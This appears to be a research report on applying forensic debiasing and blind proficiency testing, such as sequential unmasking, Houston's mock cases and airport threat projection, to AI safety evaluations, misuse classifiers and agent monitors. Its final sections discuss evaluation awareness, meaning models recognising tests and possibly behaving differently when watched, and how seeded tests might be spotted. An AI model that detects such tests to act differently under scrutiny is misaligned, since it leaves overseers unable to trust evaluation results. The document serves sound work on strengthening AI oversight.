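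Dror and Kukucka expanded the method in 2021 to cover work with no reference sample, such as pathology and crime scene investigation. In their version, a laboratory orders all information by three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly the information pushes an examiner towards one conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning varies between readers. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet that scores each criterion from 1 to 5, with high scores for information that is biasing, subjective or irrelevant. Examiners should see low-scoring information first and high-scoring information late or never.

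| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A computer's ranking of possible fingerprint matches | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Knowing that the result is key to someone's case | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Quigley-McBride and colleagues based these suggested ratings on experiments but did not measure them. They add that a laboratory could withhold from the examiner any information rated above a cutoff, but they don't specify the cutoff, so a laboratory that adopts the scheme to guard against convenient thresholds would have to choose this one itself.

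Quigley-McBride and colleagues illustrate the worksheet with the case of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the Madrid train bombings with "100%" certainty. A database search had ranked his fingerprint as similar to one from the scene. The examiners compared the two prints side by side and knew that he was on a watch list. The colleagues who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion. Under the proposed procedure, a different analyst would have run the search and shuffled the candidates. The main analyst would have judged them in random order, seen the computer's rankings only afterwards, and justified any change of mind in writing. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory moved towards a more linear approach, partly in response to the official inquiry into the error.

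### Experiments on contextual bias

The largest effect comes from an experiment on gunshot deaths. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) recruited 252 people through a professional organisation for medical examiners and showed them all the same autopsy photographs from four real cases. Half of the groups, chosen at random, also received a story and scene pictures that suggested suicide, while the others received a version that suggested homicide. One case was a security guard with a single wound to the back of the head. In the suicide version, police lost sight of her and then heard a single shot, whereas in the homicide version, police fired as she raised her gun.

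Across the four cases, participants given the suicide stories reached 153 final verdicts of suicide and 25 of homicide. Those given the homicide stories reached 10 verdicts of suicide and 181 of homicide. In the security guard's case, 22 participants in one group called the death a homicide from the photographs alone, and 2 called it a suicide. After the suicide story, 3 called it a homicide and 28 called it a suicide.

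This shows that context can overwhelm physical evidence, but the participants may have been right to rely on context, because how someone died depends on the circumstances and a photograph of one wound reveals little about who fired. Participants also left nearly half of the final answers blank.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, all innocent. The experimenters assigned the candidates' software similarity scores and criminal histories at random, so neither could help identify the perpetrator. Participants still judged a candidate as more similar if they believed that the software had given that face a high score, or that the person had committed similar crimes. In the task with software scores, 74% picked one of the innocent candidates, as did 57% in the task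 with criminal histories. Some would have done so anyway, so the measure of bias is the pull towards the candidate with the high score, not those percentages. A specialist who labels a request as harmful or harmless while looking at the misuse classifier's score is in much the same position.

Experiments with working examiners are smaller. In one that Krane and colleagues describe, Dror and Charlton gave six fingerprint experts a total of 48 chances to depart from an established conclusion. The experts abandoned a match in 5 of 24 cases and an exclusion in 1 of 24, or 12.5% overall. That is not far above the rate of ordinary inconsistency. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice changed their conclusions 10% of the time.

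Thompson (2018), in *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science*, reports an experiment in which 46 bloodstain examiners each judged 12 patterns that a laboratory had made by known methods. Investigative information and other scientific findings swayed them, but a colleague's reported opinion did not, even though the worksheet rates that kind of information 4 for biasing power. Laboratories should probably not treat such ratings as settled.

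The effect relevant to threshold tuning is the change in how much similarity an examiner requires. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* gives the example of a fingerprint examiner who sees photographs of murder victims and unconsciously lowers the threshold for declaring a match. It also describes a mathematical model in which small shifts in that threshold greatly change the accuracy of verdicts.

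### Whether unmasking itself reduces error

The evidence that context sways people is much stronger than the evidence that sequential unmasking helps. An early experiment by Miller seems to support sequential unmasking. As Krane and colleagues recount it, six handwriting examiners received suggestive information and samples from one suspect. Four wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed three forged cheques, one could not decide, and one was right. Six others received no such information and samples from three suspects, and all six were right. However, either the missing context or the alternative suspects could explain the second group's better results. With six people in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

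In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested whether delaying irrelevant information reduces bias. They taught 308 people, mostly laypeople, to use a short checklist that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, then asked how closely each would follow its score in a final assessment. One group saw only the relevant facts of the case, another also saw irrelevant facts from the start, and a third saw the irrelevant facts after completing the checklist. Irrelevant facts led people to depart from the score, and the data were about 23 times more likely if this bias was real than if it was not. Delaying those facts did not help, and the data were about six times more likely if the order made no difference than if it did.

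Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the expanded method would have examiners exclude irrelevant information rather than read it later. They also criticised the experimenters for telling all participants the correct checklist score, which no real assessor learns. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere replied that forensic psychologists have little guidance on which information to use and probably often rely on irrelevant facts. They said that telling participants the correct score gave everyone the same starting point. They agreed that other parts of the method, such as documenting changes, remain untested, and that future studies need experts.

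The objection about feedback is stronger than it may appear. Sequencing is supposed to protect the first judgement, here the checklist score, but the experimenters replaced everyone's score with the correct one. They tested instead whether an untainted first step protects a later judgement that people can make however they like, and found that it did not.

The gunshot experiment supports the same conclusion. Adding up the final verdicts that Dror and colleagues report for each group shows that 52% agreed with the story when the story came first and 74% when the photographs came first. Participants who first recorded a judgement of the physical evidence followed the story more often, perhaps because they had heard it last, so the early judgement did not anchor them. An AI developer that copies sequential unmasking therefore has to either treat the early judgement as the verdict or make it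 hard to change. A committee that files the blind grades and then discusses the launch with all the information available may get no benefit from the blind grading.

Critics within forensic science pointed out the shortage of evidence from the start. In published exchanges with Krane and colleagues, the biologist Jeffrey Wells noted that nobody knew how often such bias occurred in DNA work, and that laboratories adopting the remedy would not know whether it had worked. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner, reviewed the studies that Krane and colleagues had cited. Several used students. One with 180 mental health experts found no statistically significant bias, and one with 48 forensic science students found no effect of context. Ostrum warned that a remedy for a poorly understood problem could do more harm than the problem. The Open University's *CSI* later raised similar concerns about small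 samples, missing control groups and studies that never measured accuracy.

Krane and colleagues answered that some of Miller's students were court-qualified examiners, that expectations influence people in every field where researchers have looked, and that the remedy costs almost nothing. They concluded, "When in doubt, sequentially unmask." *Do Observer Effects Matter?* (Koppl, Charlton and colleagues, 2015) continued the dispute, rejecting another team's conclusions about the size of the effect because of flaws in that team's methods.

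Other critics argue that context makes examiners more accurate, since a suspect who has confessed is more likely to be the source of the DNA. Context may make examiners right more often, but the court hears about the confession anyway. If the confession has already influenced the DNA result, jurors will count it twice. An AI developer's committee would make the same mistake if it treated a forecast of 60% and a graded score of 61% as independent evidence when the graders had known the forecast.

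The critics' objection that these methods are too burdensome is now somewhat weaker. Thompson's team interviewed 56 laboratory managers in several countries and found that some laboratories already used methods that others had dismissed as impractical. A few even worked faster, because examiners no longer spent time on irrelevant case details. Still, most of the 174 American laboratory directors who answered a survey had not introduced such procedures.

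### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists face the same temptation, though with less emotion involved. A team tends to stop looking for mistakes once it gets the value it expects. Blind analysis counters this by hiding the result until the team has finalized its method.

When the answer is a single number, the usual technique is to have software add a secret constant, called a hidden offset, to the result. The analysts work with the shifted value, so they can see how much a new calibration moves the result but not whether it moves it towards the value they expect. Someone removes the offset after they agree the analysis is finished. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures how subatomic particles called muons wobble in a magnetic field, built the offset into its hardware. Two people outside the collaboration set the experiment's main clock to a secret frequency, so the analysts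 could count ticks but did not know exactly how long each one lasted. The collaboration learned the frequency in 2021, after its members voted to reveal it.

In a search for rare events, physicists instead hide the signal region, the part of the data where a new particle would show up, which they define in advance. They use simulations and the rest of the data to choose the rules for selecting events and to predict how many ordinary events should fall in the hidden region. Then they reveal the region and count the events in it.

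Hiding the data until the analysis is fixed does not end all argument about later changes. When the XENON100 dark matter experiment unblinded its signal region in 2011, it found six events where it expected about 1.8 from background. Three turned out to be electronic noise, and the team removed them with a rule it devised afterwards. Background alone would produce six or more events about 1% of the time, so the removal turned a surprising result into an unremarkable one. Few readers would object, because the team disclosed the change and the noise was visible in the recorded signals. But a procedure that forbade any change after unblinding would have forced the team to publish a misleading count.

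Evaluators need to debug their tools and prompts, and blind analysis suits that need better than the forensic method does. Physicists who use blind analysis see nearly all their data and can debug freely, because it hides only which way a choice pushes the answer. A forensic examiner, by contrast, begins with almost no information about the case.

### A staged procedure for the classifier and the biology evaluation

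For the hypothetical cyber misuse classifier, the harmful requests can be treated as the closed signal region. A coordinator, like the forensic case manager, holds all the scores and releases them in stages.

| Stage | Who decides | What they see | What stays hidden | What they sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Security specialists | The text of each request | The classifier's scores | A label for each request, with confidence from 1 to 5 |
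| Threshold | Classifier team | Scores of the 10,000 harmless requests | Scores of the 100 harmful requests; launch date | The lowest flag threshold with a false positive rate of at most 2% |
| Opening | Classifier team and coordinator | Scores of the harmful requests | Launch date; customers' complaints | The detection rate, and a pass or fail against the promised 80% |
| Deployment | Product leadership | Everything | Nothing | The decision, with reasons for any departure from the result |

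Suppose the rule gives a threshold of 0.67, and the coordinator then opens the harmful scores and finds that the classifier flagged 83 of the 100 requests. Since nobody used those requests to choose the threshold, they work as a holdout set, provided nobody trained the classifier on them either. The team could instead set the threshold on the harmful scores and then open the harmless ones, but harmful requests are scarce. A detection rate based on 100 of them already has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and using them to choose the threshold would also make the estimate too optimistic. Choosing the threshold on 10,000 harmless requests makes the false positive estimate only very slightly too optimistic.

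After the opening, the team will want to recheck the 17 missed requests, some of which may be harmless. If specialists recheck only those, every correction will raise the detection rate. The coordinator should instead mix the missed requests with an equal number that the classifier caught and send them to new specialists, who see neither the scores nor the earlier labels. Only requests that the first specialists labelled with low confidence should be eligible for rechecking, as in the 2015 forensic procedure.

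The biology evaluation needs more people, because whoever prompts the model has to know a great deal about it.

| Stage | Who decides | What they see | What stays hidden | What they sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Elicitation team | The model's identity; results on practice questions | The 200 sealed questions; launch date | The final prompts and tools, and a record of the ten days' work |
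| Exclusions | Engineer | Logs of each run; results of the search for leaked questions | All answers and marks | A list of faulty runs and leaked questions |
| Grading | Two specialists | Coded answers, mixed with answers from an older model and from human specialists | Which source wrote each answer; running totals; launch date | A mark for each answer, with confidence from 1 to 5 |
| Verdict | Evaluation panel | Total and margin of error for each coded source; the 60% cutoff | Which code is the new model; launch date; commercial stakes | "Below the cutoff" or "not below" for every code |
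| Release | Safety committee, then leadership | The model's identity, then the launch date and commercial stakes | Nothing | The release decision, and a signed reason for any change to an earlier stage |

The launch date and commercial stakes come last because they would score badly on the forensic worksheet. They closely resemble the knowledge that a result is key to someone's case, which Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate 5 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance. Leadership may legitimately weigh them when deciding what to do about a dangerous model, but they have no bearing on whether the model is dangerous. Thompson similarly recommends that laboratories analyzing bloodstains separate what the pattern itself supports from a wider theory of the crime.

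The panel has to give a verdict on every coded source, which makes it harder to change the standard for just one. If its members call 61% "not substantial", they must accept that the same standard might also rate the human specialists "not substantial". Mixing the sources this way resembles a police line-up, and Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the biasing power of evidence line-ups at 2, compared with 4 for single-suspect comparisons.

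At the engineer's stage, removing the ten leaked questions lowered the score from 61% to 59.5%. If the leak had made no difference, an engineer who could not see which answers were correct would have dropped about six correct answers and four wrong ones, and the score would have stayed at about 61%. If the score falls even though the engineer could not see the marks, the leak probably inflated it, and the developer can say so with some credibility.

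This procedure makes grading more expensive. If the coordinator adds 600 answers from the older model and 200 from human specialists to the new model's 600, the graders have to mark 1,400 answers instead of 600. But the developer can also compare the older model's score with its earlier one to see whether the graders have become stricter or more lenient.

### Where the procedure transfers well and badly

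Sequential unmasking transfers best to people who grade written answers or read transcripts. Regrading three borderline answers in each run was enough to lower the hypothetical model's score below 60%, and graders who do not know the total or the source cannot aim for that result. If a language model does the grading, the coordinator can control exactly what it receives. Human graders may recognise a new model by its style or by answers that are too good for the old one. The coordinator can measure this by asking them afterwards to guess the source of each answer. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding worked.

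People who review monitor alerts also read ambiguous transcripts, but under time pressure. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert leaves no time for five stages. It would be enough for a reviewer to read the transcript and record a judgement before learning the monitor's score and whose work the alert would stop.

Blind grading adds little when a computer produces the score. On a test such as ExploitBench, an attack on a piece of software either works or fails. The team still chooses which items, runs and checkpoints to count, and the physicists' methods suit those choices better. A coordinator could add a secret offset of up to ten points to the displayed total while the team repairs tools and settles exclusions. The team could then see, for example, that a repair raised the score by two points, but not whether the model had crossed the cutoff. This works only if the team cannot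 add up the individual results, which is hard to arrange when the same engineers maintain the test and read its output.

Masking may fail entirely in a small team. If a developer has one important model in testing, the people who trained it will recognise it despite a code name, and they probably know the launch date too. Outside graders can be kept unaware of both, but they still know who is paying them. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model*, cite a study in which psychologists and psychiatrists rated offenders as more dangerous when they believed that the prosecution, rather than the defence, had hired them. A coordinator could reduce this effect by not telling graders which company commissioned the work, but only if the grading firm has several clients.

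Withholding information can also damage the investigation. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a *Letter to the Editor*, discuss the pathologist who, to avoid bias, declined to watch the video of George Floyd's arrest before performing the autopsy. They argue that the circumstances of a death in custody are the starting point of an autopsy and should not be withheld. They suggest instead that investigators imagine the same facts with the identities changed and ask whether they would reach the same conclusion. An AI developer could ask whether its committee would accept the same argument about a competitor's model.

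As with the autopsy, the elicitation team needs information that could also bias its work. It has to know which model it is testing, what tools the model was trained to use and why the model failed on earlier attempts, or it will mistake a bad prompt for a lack of ability. It also has to see practice scores, from which it can guess the final result. Even under the staged procedure, the team can therefore stop trying once the scores look comfortably low. Masking cannot prevent that, so the developer has to rely on the minimum elicitation budget in its preregistered plan and on someone with no stake in the launch to check that the team spent it.

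## The case for blind proficiency testing of the running system

Registering a plan and masking evaluators protect a single decision made on a known date. But a misuse classifier or monitor runs for months afterwards, and an engineer can change its flag threshold at any time. Suppose the hypothetical cyber classifier passes a clean holdout test at a threshold of 0.70 and goes into service. Six weeks later, customers are complaining about blocked requests, and someone raises the threshold to 0.90. The preregistered plan and the test result then describe a system the developer no longer runs.

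A blind proficiency test checks a system in service by adding a case with a known answer to ordinary work, without the examiner knowing that the case is a test. The best-documented programme is in a forensic laboratory, and airports in many countries run similar tests.

### Open and blind tests

Accredited forensic laboratories must take proficiency tests, but nearly all of these are open, meaning the analysts know which cases are tests. Laboratory policy usually requires analysts to treat a test like routine work. When the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced that it would start blind testing, its quality director, Lori Wilson, conceded that people who know about a test are likely to be "hypersensitive" and more careful than usual.

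Extra care can raise test scores considerably. When the US Centers for Disease Control compared open and blind tests in clinical laboratories, most laboratories had perfect scores on the open tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the blind ones. Laboratories had given the open samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them elsewhere for a second analysis. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a national study from 1977 in which laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on blind samples than on open ones.

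An open test measures what a laboratory can do when it tries, so measuring its usual performance requires a blind test. A holdout test of a classifier is open in this sense, because the developer picks the day, the software version and the flag threshold, and nothing obliges it to keep that version or threshold afterwards.

### How Houston makes a mock case

The Houston Forensic Science Center does most of its work for the city's police. Its programme began with blood alcohol tests, where a mock case goes through these steps.

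1. The Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections and reports to executive management, buys tubes of blood with known alcohol concentrations. It records the concentrations and removes the vendor's labels.
2. Its staff invent a drunk driver, with a name, a date of birth, a licence number and a Houston address. They take a genuine case number from the police records system, fill in the usual form and seal the tubes in the kit that police officers use.
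3. They or the evidence technicians take the kit to the police property room, where it gets a barcode like any other evidence.
4. The kit travels to the laboratory with real evidence and goes to an analyst at random. The laboratory's computer system can hide its status from everyone outside the Quality Division.
5. The Quality Division compares the reported concentration with the one it recorded. The result is satisfactory if the true value lies within the report's margin of error.

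Most other kinds of evidence also need a request from a police officer. Several officers have let the Quality Division submit requests in their names. The division tells them about each request so that they do not reveal the test if an analyst calls with a question.

By 2018 the centre was aiming for mock cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly output. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Supplies were cheap except in toxicology, where they cost about $29,000 in 2018.

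### Results from 901 mock cases

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the Quality Division submitted 973 blind samples and the laboratory completed 901 of them. Analysts recognised 51 as tests. In 40 of the 901, firearms examiners knew they were repeating a colleague's work without seeing the conclusion, so the question of recognition did not apply. Excluding those 40, the recognition rate was 5.9% (51 of 861).

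| Section | Completed | Recognised as tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| DNA, digital and audio/video | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Analysts recognised some tests from small details. The handwriting on some toxicology forms was too neat for a police officer, so Quality Division staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Several kits with consecutive case numbers arrived in one batch. One analyst noticed fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would hold, and a firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The centre gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for correctly reporting a test and charges them one dollar for a wrong guess. The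 count of 51 would probably be lower without that reward, and it excludes any test that an analyst recognised but did not report.

Hundl and colleagues report that the laboratory completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. This is stronger evidence for the sections that had more cases. With no failures in 381 toxicology cases, the true failure rate in that section is probably below 0.8%, at 95% confidence. The firearms section also had no failures, but it had only 25 cases, so its true rate could be as high as 11%.

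The toxicology result is also more trustworthy because the vendor's certificate establishes the correct answer. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) analyses the first 317 of these cases. Analysts found no alcohol in any of the 89 negative samples. The 228 positive samples had five target concentrations, and the average results were between 0.4% and 6.3% below target, within the laboratory's stated uncertainty of about 9%. The samples with a target of 0.08, the legal limit for drivers in Texas, measured between 0.073 and 0.078. All of these results counted as satisfactory, even though they were below the limit. A record of only passes and failures would not have shown that the average results were consistently low, so a tester should keep the measurements too.

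The firearms section's managers make the mock evidence used to test their own staff, decide what result to expect and help judge whether the answer is satisfactory. The staff can also give an answer that is very hard to mark wrong.

### "Inconclusive" as a movable threshold

A firearms examiner compares marks on bullets or cartridge cases and reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns fired them) or "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 mock cases from December 2015 to June 2021, in which examiners made 570 determinations. None was unsatisfactory, and no examiner matched items from different guns or eliminated items from the same gun.

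For 558 of the determinations, it was known whether the items matched, and examiners answered "inconclusive" in 225 of those (40%). They did so in 119 of the 386 comparisons (31%) where the same gun had fired both items and in 106 of the 143 (74%) where different guns had. They correctly ruled out a match in the other 37 different-gun comparisons.

The error rate for those 143 comparisons depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. It is 0% if they count as correct, 74% if they count as errors, and 0% (0 out of 37) if they are left out. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* describes researchers who have recalculated earlier studies in several of these ways.

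*How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) explains why an examiner's choice of answer works like a threshold. An examiner who must say "match" or "no match" needs one threshold on a scale of similarity. An examiner who may also say "inconclusive" has two, declaring a match above the higher one and an elimination below the lower one, and can move them apart when errors would do more harm. In one of Albright's examples, where the evidence is poor, an examiner with a single threshold is wrong 28% of the time. If similarity follows two bell curves that produce this figure, one for matching pairs and one for non-matching pairs, the same examiner could decline to answer the most doubtful 60% of comparisons and be wrong on only 14% of the rest. Declining 92% would lower the error rate to 6%, without the examiner becoming any better at comparing bullets.

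Examiners can reasonably defend inconclusive answers, because some bullets are too damaged to support any conclusion and forcing an answer would produce mistakes that could convict someone. Neuman and colleagues deliberately included hard items, such as bullets from guns that mark them poorly. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) write in *Reply to Kukucka* that their study of handwriting examiners counted inconclusive answers neither as errors nor as correct decisions. That is fair if readers see the rates of both errors and correct decisions, but a reader who sees only the low error rate will think the examiners resolved far more cases than they did. According to *A call for open science in forensics*, examiners in a large firearms study called well over 40% of comparisons inconclusive, and where each examiner placed the two thresholds directly affected the measured accuracy.

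Before each test, Houston could have recorded which items lacked enough detail for a conclusion, and this would have settled whether its inconclusive answers were justified. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that the managers did not do this consistently, and they recommend it for the future. Without that record, someone had to judge whether "inconclusive" was acceptable after the examiner had given that answer, which leaves room for post hoc threshold tuning in the testing programme itself.

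People who review an AI monitor's alerts have similar options, such as "needs more context" or "refer to another team". A tester has to decide before the test how to count those answers. If a reviewer answers "needs more context" to a seeded harmful request and the customer keeps access, the safest rule is to count it as a miss and report the share of such answers separately.

### False threats in airport X-ray queues

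Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people who search for rare things tend to miss them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately afterwards that the threat was false. The system records the screener's hit rate, the share of false threats caught. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can work again (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

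The airport in that study had an average hit rate of 88%. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 of its screeners to rate 600 of the altered images, which included extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for those extras, the researchers found that 34% of images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. If screeners catch some threats because the images look fake, the 88% hit rate overstates how many real threats they would catch.

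American airports had a more basic problem with missing results. GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that nearly 14% of airports sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) no threat image results from its screener testing in 2013. TSA had switched the system off on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because the software was incompatible. It also had no process for checking whether every airport had reported, so it could miss an airport that sent no results.

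TSA also ran covert tests in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. GAO reports that when an independent contractor ran similar tests, the results indicated that TSA's tests had overstated screeners' performance. This supports using outside testers, although they are not always stricter. In 2010 TSA replaced an outside contractor with its own staff for screeners' annual certification tests, and pass rates fell because the new examiners allowed less leeway.

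TSA officials may replace an image in the library that nearly everyone catches with a harder one, and they may adjust an image that many screeners miss if they decide it is unrealistically difficult. Both changes are sensible, but either can change the hit rate even if the screeners' skill stays the same. A developer that tests its classifier with a similar library could raise the hit rate by removing the items the classifier misses.

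### Seeding a live classifier

The same method would work for the hypothetical cyber classifier if an independent party put test requests into its live traffic. The testers might work for an outside assessor or for an office that reports to the board, but not for the team that runs the classifier.

1. Before launch, the testers assemble a pool of 2,400 harmful requests and record the correct answer for each. Nobody who trains or calibrates the classifier sees them.
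2. Each month they draw about 100 at random and send them through ordinary-looking customer accounts at random times.
3. The system treats them like any other request, by blocking them, passing them to a reviewer or letting them through.
4. The testers look up what happened to each one and mark it against the recorded answer.
5. They compare the month's detection rate with the rate at launch, using an alarm rule that they wrote down at the start.

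If the answers are recorded first, nobody can relabel a missed request as harmless. Drawing every month's items from one pool keeps the difficulty steady. Each month's rate should always be compared with the launch rate, not the previous month's, because a team could otherwise raise the threshold in steps too small to notice.

If someone raises the flag threshold from 0.70 to 0.90, the detection rate on seeded requests should fall from about 81% to about 62%. Total flags would also fall, from roughly 15,100 to 4,100 per million requests. That drop would be visible in the logs, but the team could attribute it to fewer false alarms or fewer attackers. Neither explanation can account for the lower detection rate on the seeded requests, because their number and content have not changed.

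The testers can learn more by choosing some items according to the scores the monitor gave them at launch. Suppose they send 20 requests that scored between 0.70 and 0.75 and 20 that scored above 0.95. If only the first group stops being flagged, someone has probably raised the threshold. If both groups get through, the cause is more likely to be a software failure or an overloaded review team. The tests cannot show why anyone changed the threshold or whether the old one was any good, but the testers can use the results to decide when to ask for the record of changes.

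OpenAI already runs systems that testers could seed in this way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for customers, and a similar internal system that pages people who can stop the work. A seeded alert would test the whole chain, including whether staff halt a process when they cannot clear an alert within OpenAI's 30-minute limit.

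### How many seeded items it takes

Suppose a monitor caught 90% of seeded items at launch, and the testers want to notice if the rate falls to 80%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in any month and want an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the standard formula for the number of items is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

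For rates of 90% and 80%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4, or about 0.83. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 69 items. Replacing 0.84 with 1.645, for a 95% chance of noticing the difference, gives 133 items.

| Fall in detection rate | Items for an 80% chance of noticing | Items for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 81% to 62% (threshold raised from 0.70 to 0.90) | 31 | 58 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 133 |
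| 90% to 85% | 253 | 468 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,471 | 2,642 |

These figures assume that the testers know the launch rate precisely. If they have to estimate it from an equally small sample, they need 157 items in each period, instead of 69, to notice a fall from 90% to 80%.

A workable rule for 100 test items a month is to raise an alarm if the monitor misses 16 or more. If the true detection rate is 90%, an alarm will occur by chance in 4% of months, or about once every two years. If the rate has fallen to 80%, the chance of an alarm is 87% in the first month and 98% within two.

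Small changes are much harder to catch. A fall in the detection rate from 90% to 88% lets through a fifth more attacks, but the testers would need more than a year of monthly samples to have a good chance of seeing it. A careful team could therefore tune a threshold slightly without the testers noticing, unless the test items score close to the threshold.

The number of seeded items a test needs hardly depends on the volume of traffic, so testing is easier for AI systems that handle many requests. Houston's firearms section completed 51 mock cases in five and a half years, fewer than the 69 needed to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. A classifier that handles a million requests a month could receive 69 seeded items in an afternoon.

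### Realism, contaminated records and hazardous content

Reviewers can recognise seeded requests as tests, just as neat handwriting gave away tests in Houston. For example, a new account with no history that sends one perfectly worded request for attack code does not look like a real customer's. Testers can give accounts a plausible history and adapt requests from real incidents. They can also copy Houston by rewarding reviewers who report a suspected test and explain what gave it away, although Hundl and colleagues say the reward made analysts "hyperaware" of the programme.

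Staff may also learn the schedule. If the testers send exactly 100 items every month, reviewers who have spotted most of them by the 20th can relax for the rest of the month. The testers should vary the monthly number at random and avoid sending items in batches.

Seeded items also distort the developer's records. In the running example, a million requests include about 100 harmful ones, so adding 100 seeded items doubles the apparent number of attacks. At a threshold of 0.70, the classifier would catch about 162 harmful requests instead of 81, and a developer that published this figure would report twice as much misuse as it had really caught. The testers have to give the people who compile the statistics a list of seeded items to remove, but only after the reviewers have finished with those items. They also have to stop the system from reporting an invented customer to the police or adding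 the items to the next classifier's training data. Houston takes similar precautions with criminal databases. It keeps mock DNA profiles out of the national database and uses fingerprints only in mock cases of property and nonviolent crime, because the laboratory searches fingerprints from such cases only in the local database.

Tests can change reviewers' performance as well as measure it. Reviewers come to expect false alarms when these vastly outnumber real ones. Seeding the classifier with tests would raise the share of correct flags from one in 186 to one in 94. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation by asking students to find a letter T among many Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the experimenters mixed in extra displays with known targets, and told the students afterwards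 where the target was, the students also found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for the kind that appeared more often in the extra displays. Seeding could therefore make human reviewers more alert to attacks that resemble the tests but help little with others. The measured detection rate would then overstate how well they detect new kinds of attack.

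The people who prepare blind tests can make mistakes too. In one Houston case, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The Quality Division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. A classifier team that disputes the recorded answer for a test item should be able to appeal to specialists who do not know whether the classifier caught the item.

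The risk of producing hazardous content limits the method most in biology. If the classifier misses a seeded request for help with a weapon, the model may write a real answer. The developer can hold such answers in a sealed system where only cleared staff may read them. It can also use requests that look dangerous but have harmless answers, although these may be easier or harder for the classifier to detect than real ones. In cybersecurity, testers can aim seeded attacks at software they own. For a monitor that watches AI agents, they can insert a recorded transcript into the review queue, so no agent has to misbehave in a live system.

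### Models that recognise tests

Houston's analysts recognized about one in 17 blind tests as tests. An AI model may recognize a much larger share, and a cue that one copy of the model notices is available to every other copy. This matters when the seeded item is a temptation meant to reveal how an AI agent behaves, and when the monitor is a language model that might judge an artificial transcript differently from a real one.

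Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it examined distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment, and cites evidence that awareness increases with model size. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated evaluation awareness in 37 openly available models and found that signs of it persisted when researchers rewrote the test material. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests on Astra and cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

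A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily behave differently in one, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* treats recognition and behaviour as separate questions. But if testers cannot tell whether the model changed its behaviour, they have no reason to trust a good result. Before using seeded items, they can check whether the items are recognisable by mixing them with real traffic and asking a capable model to pick them out. If the model does better than chance, the test is not blind for models of that kind. A stronger model might succeed where this one fails, so testers have to repeat the check with each new generation.

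An ordinary misuse classifier presents less of a problem because it only assigns a score and has no stake in the outcome, so testers mainly need to make their requests resemble real ones. The engineers who set its flag threshold do have a stake, but they cannot give seeded items special treatment unless they can identify them.

### Running monitors and one-off evaluations

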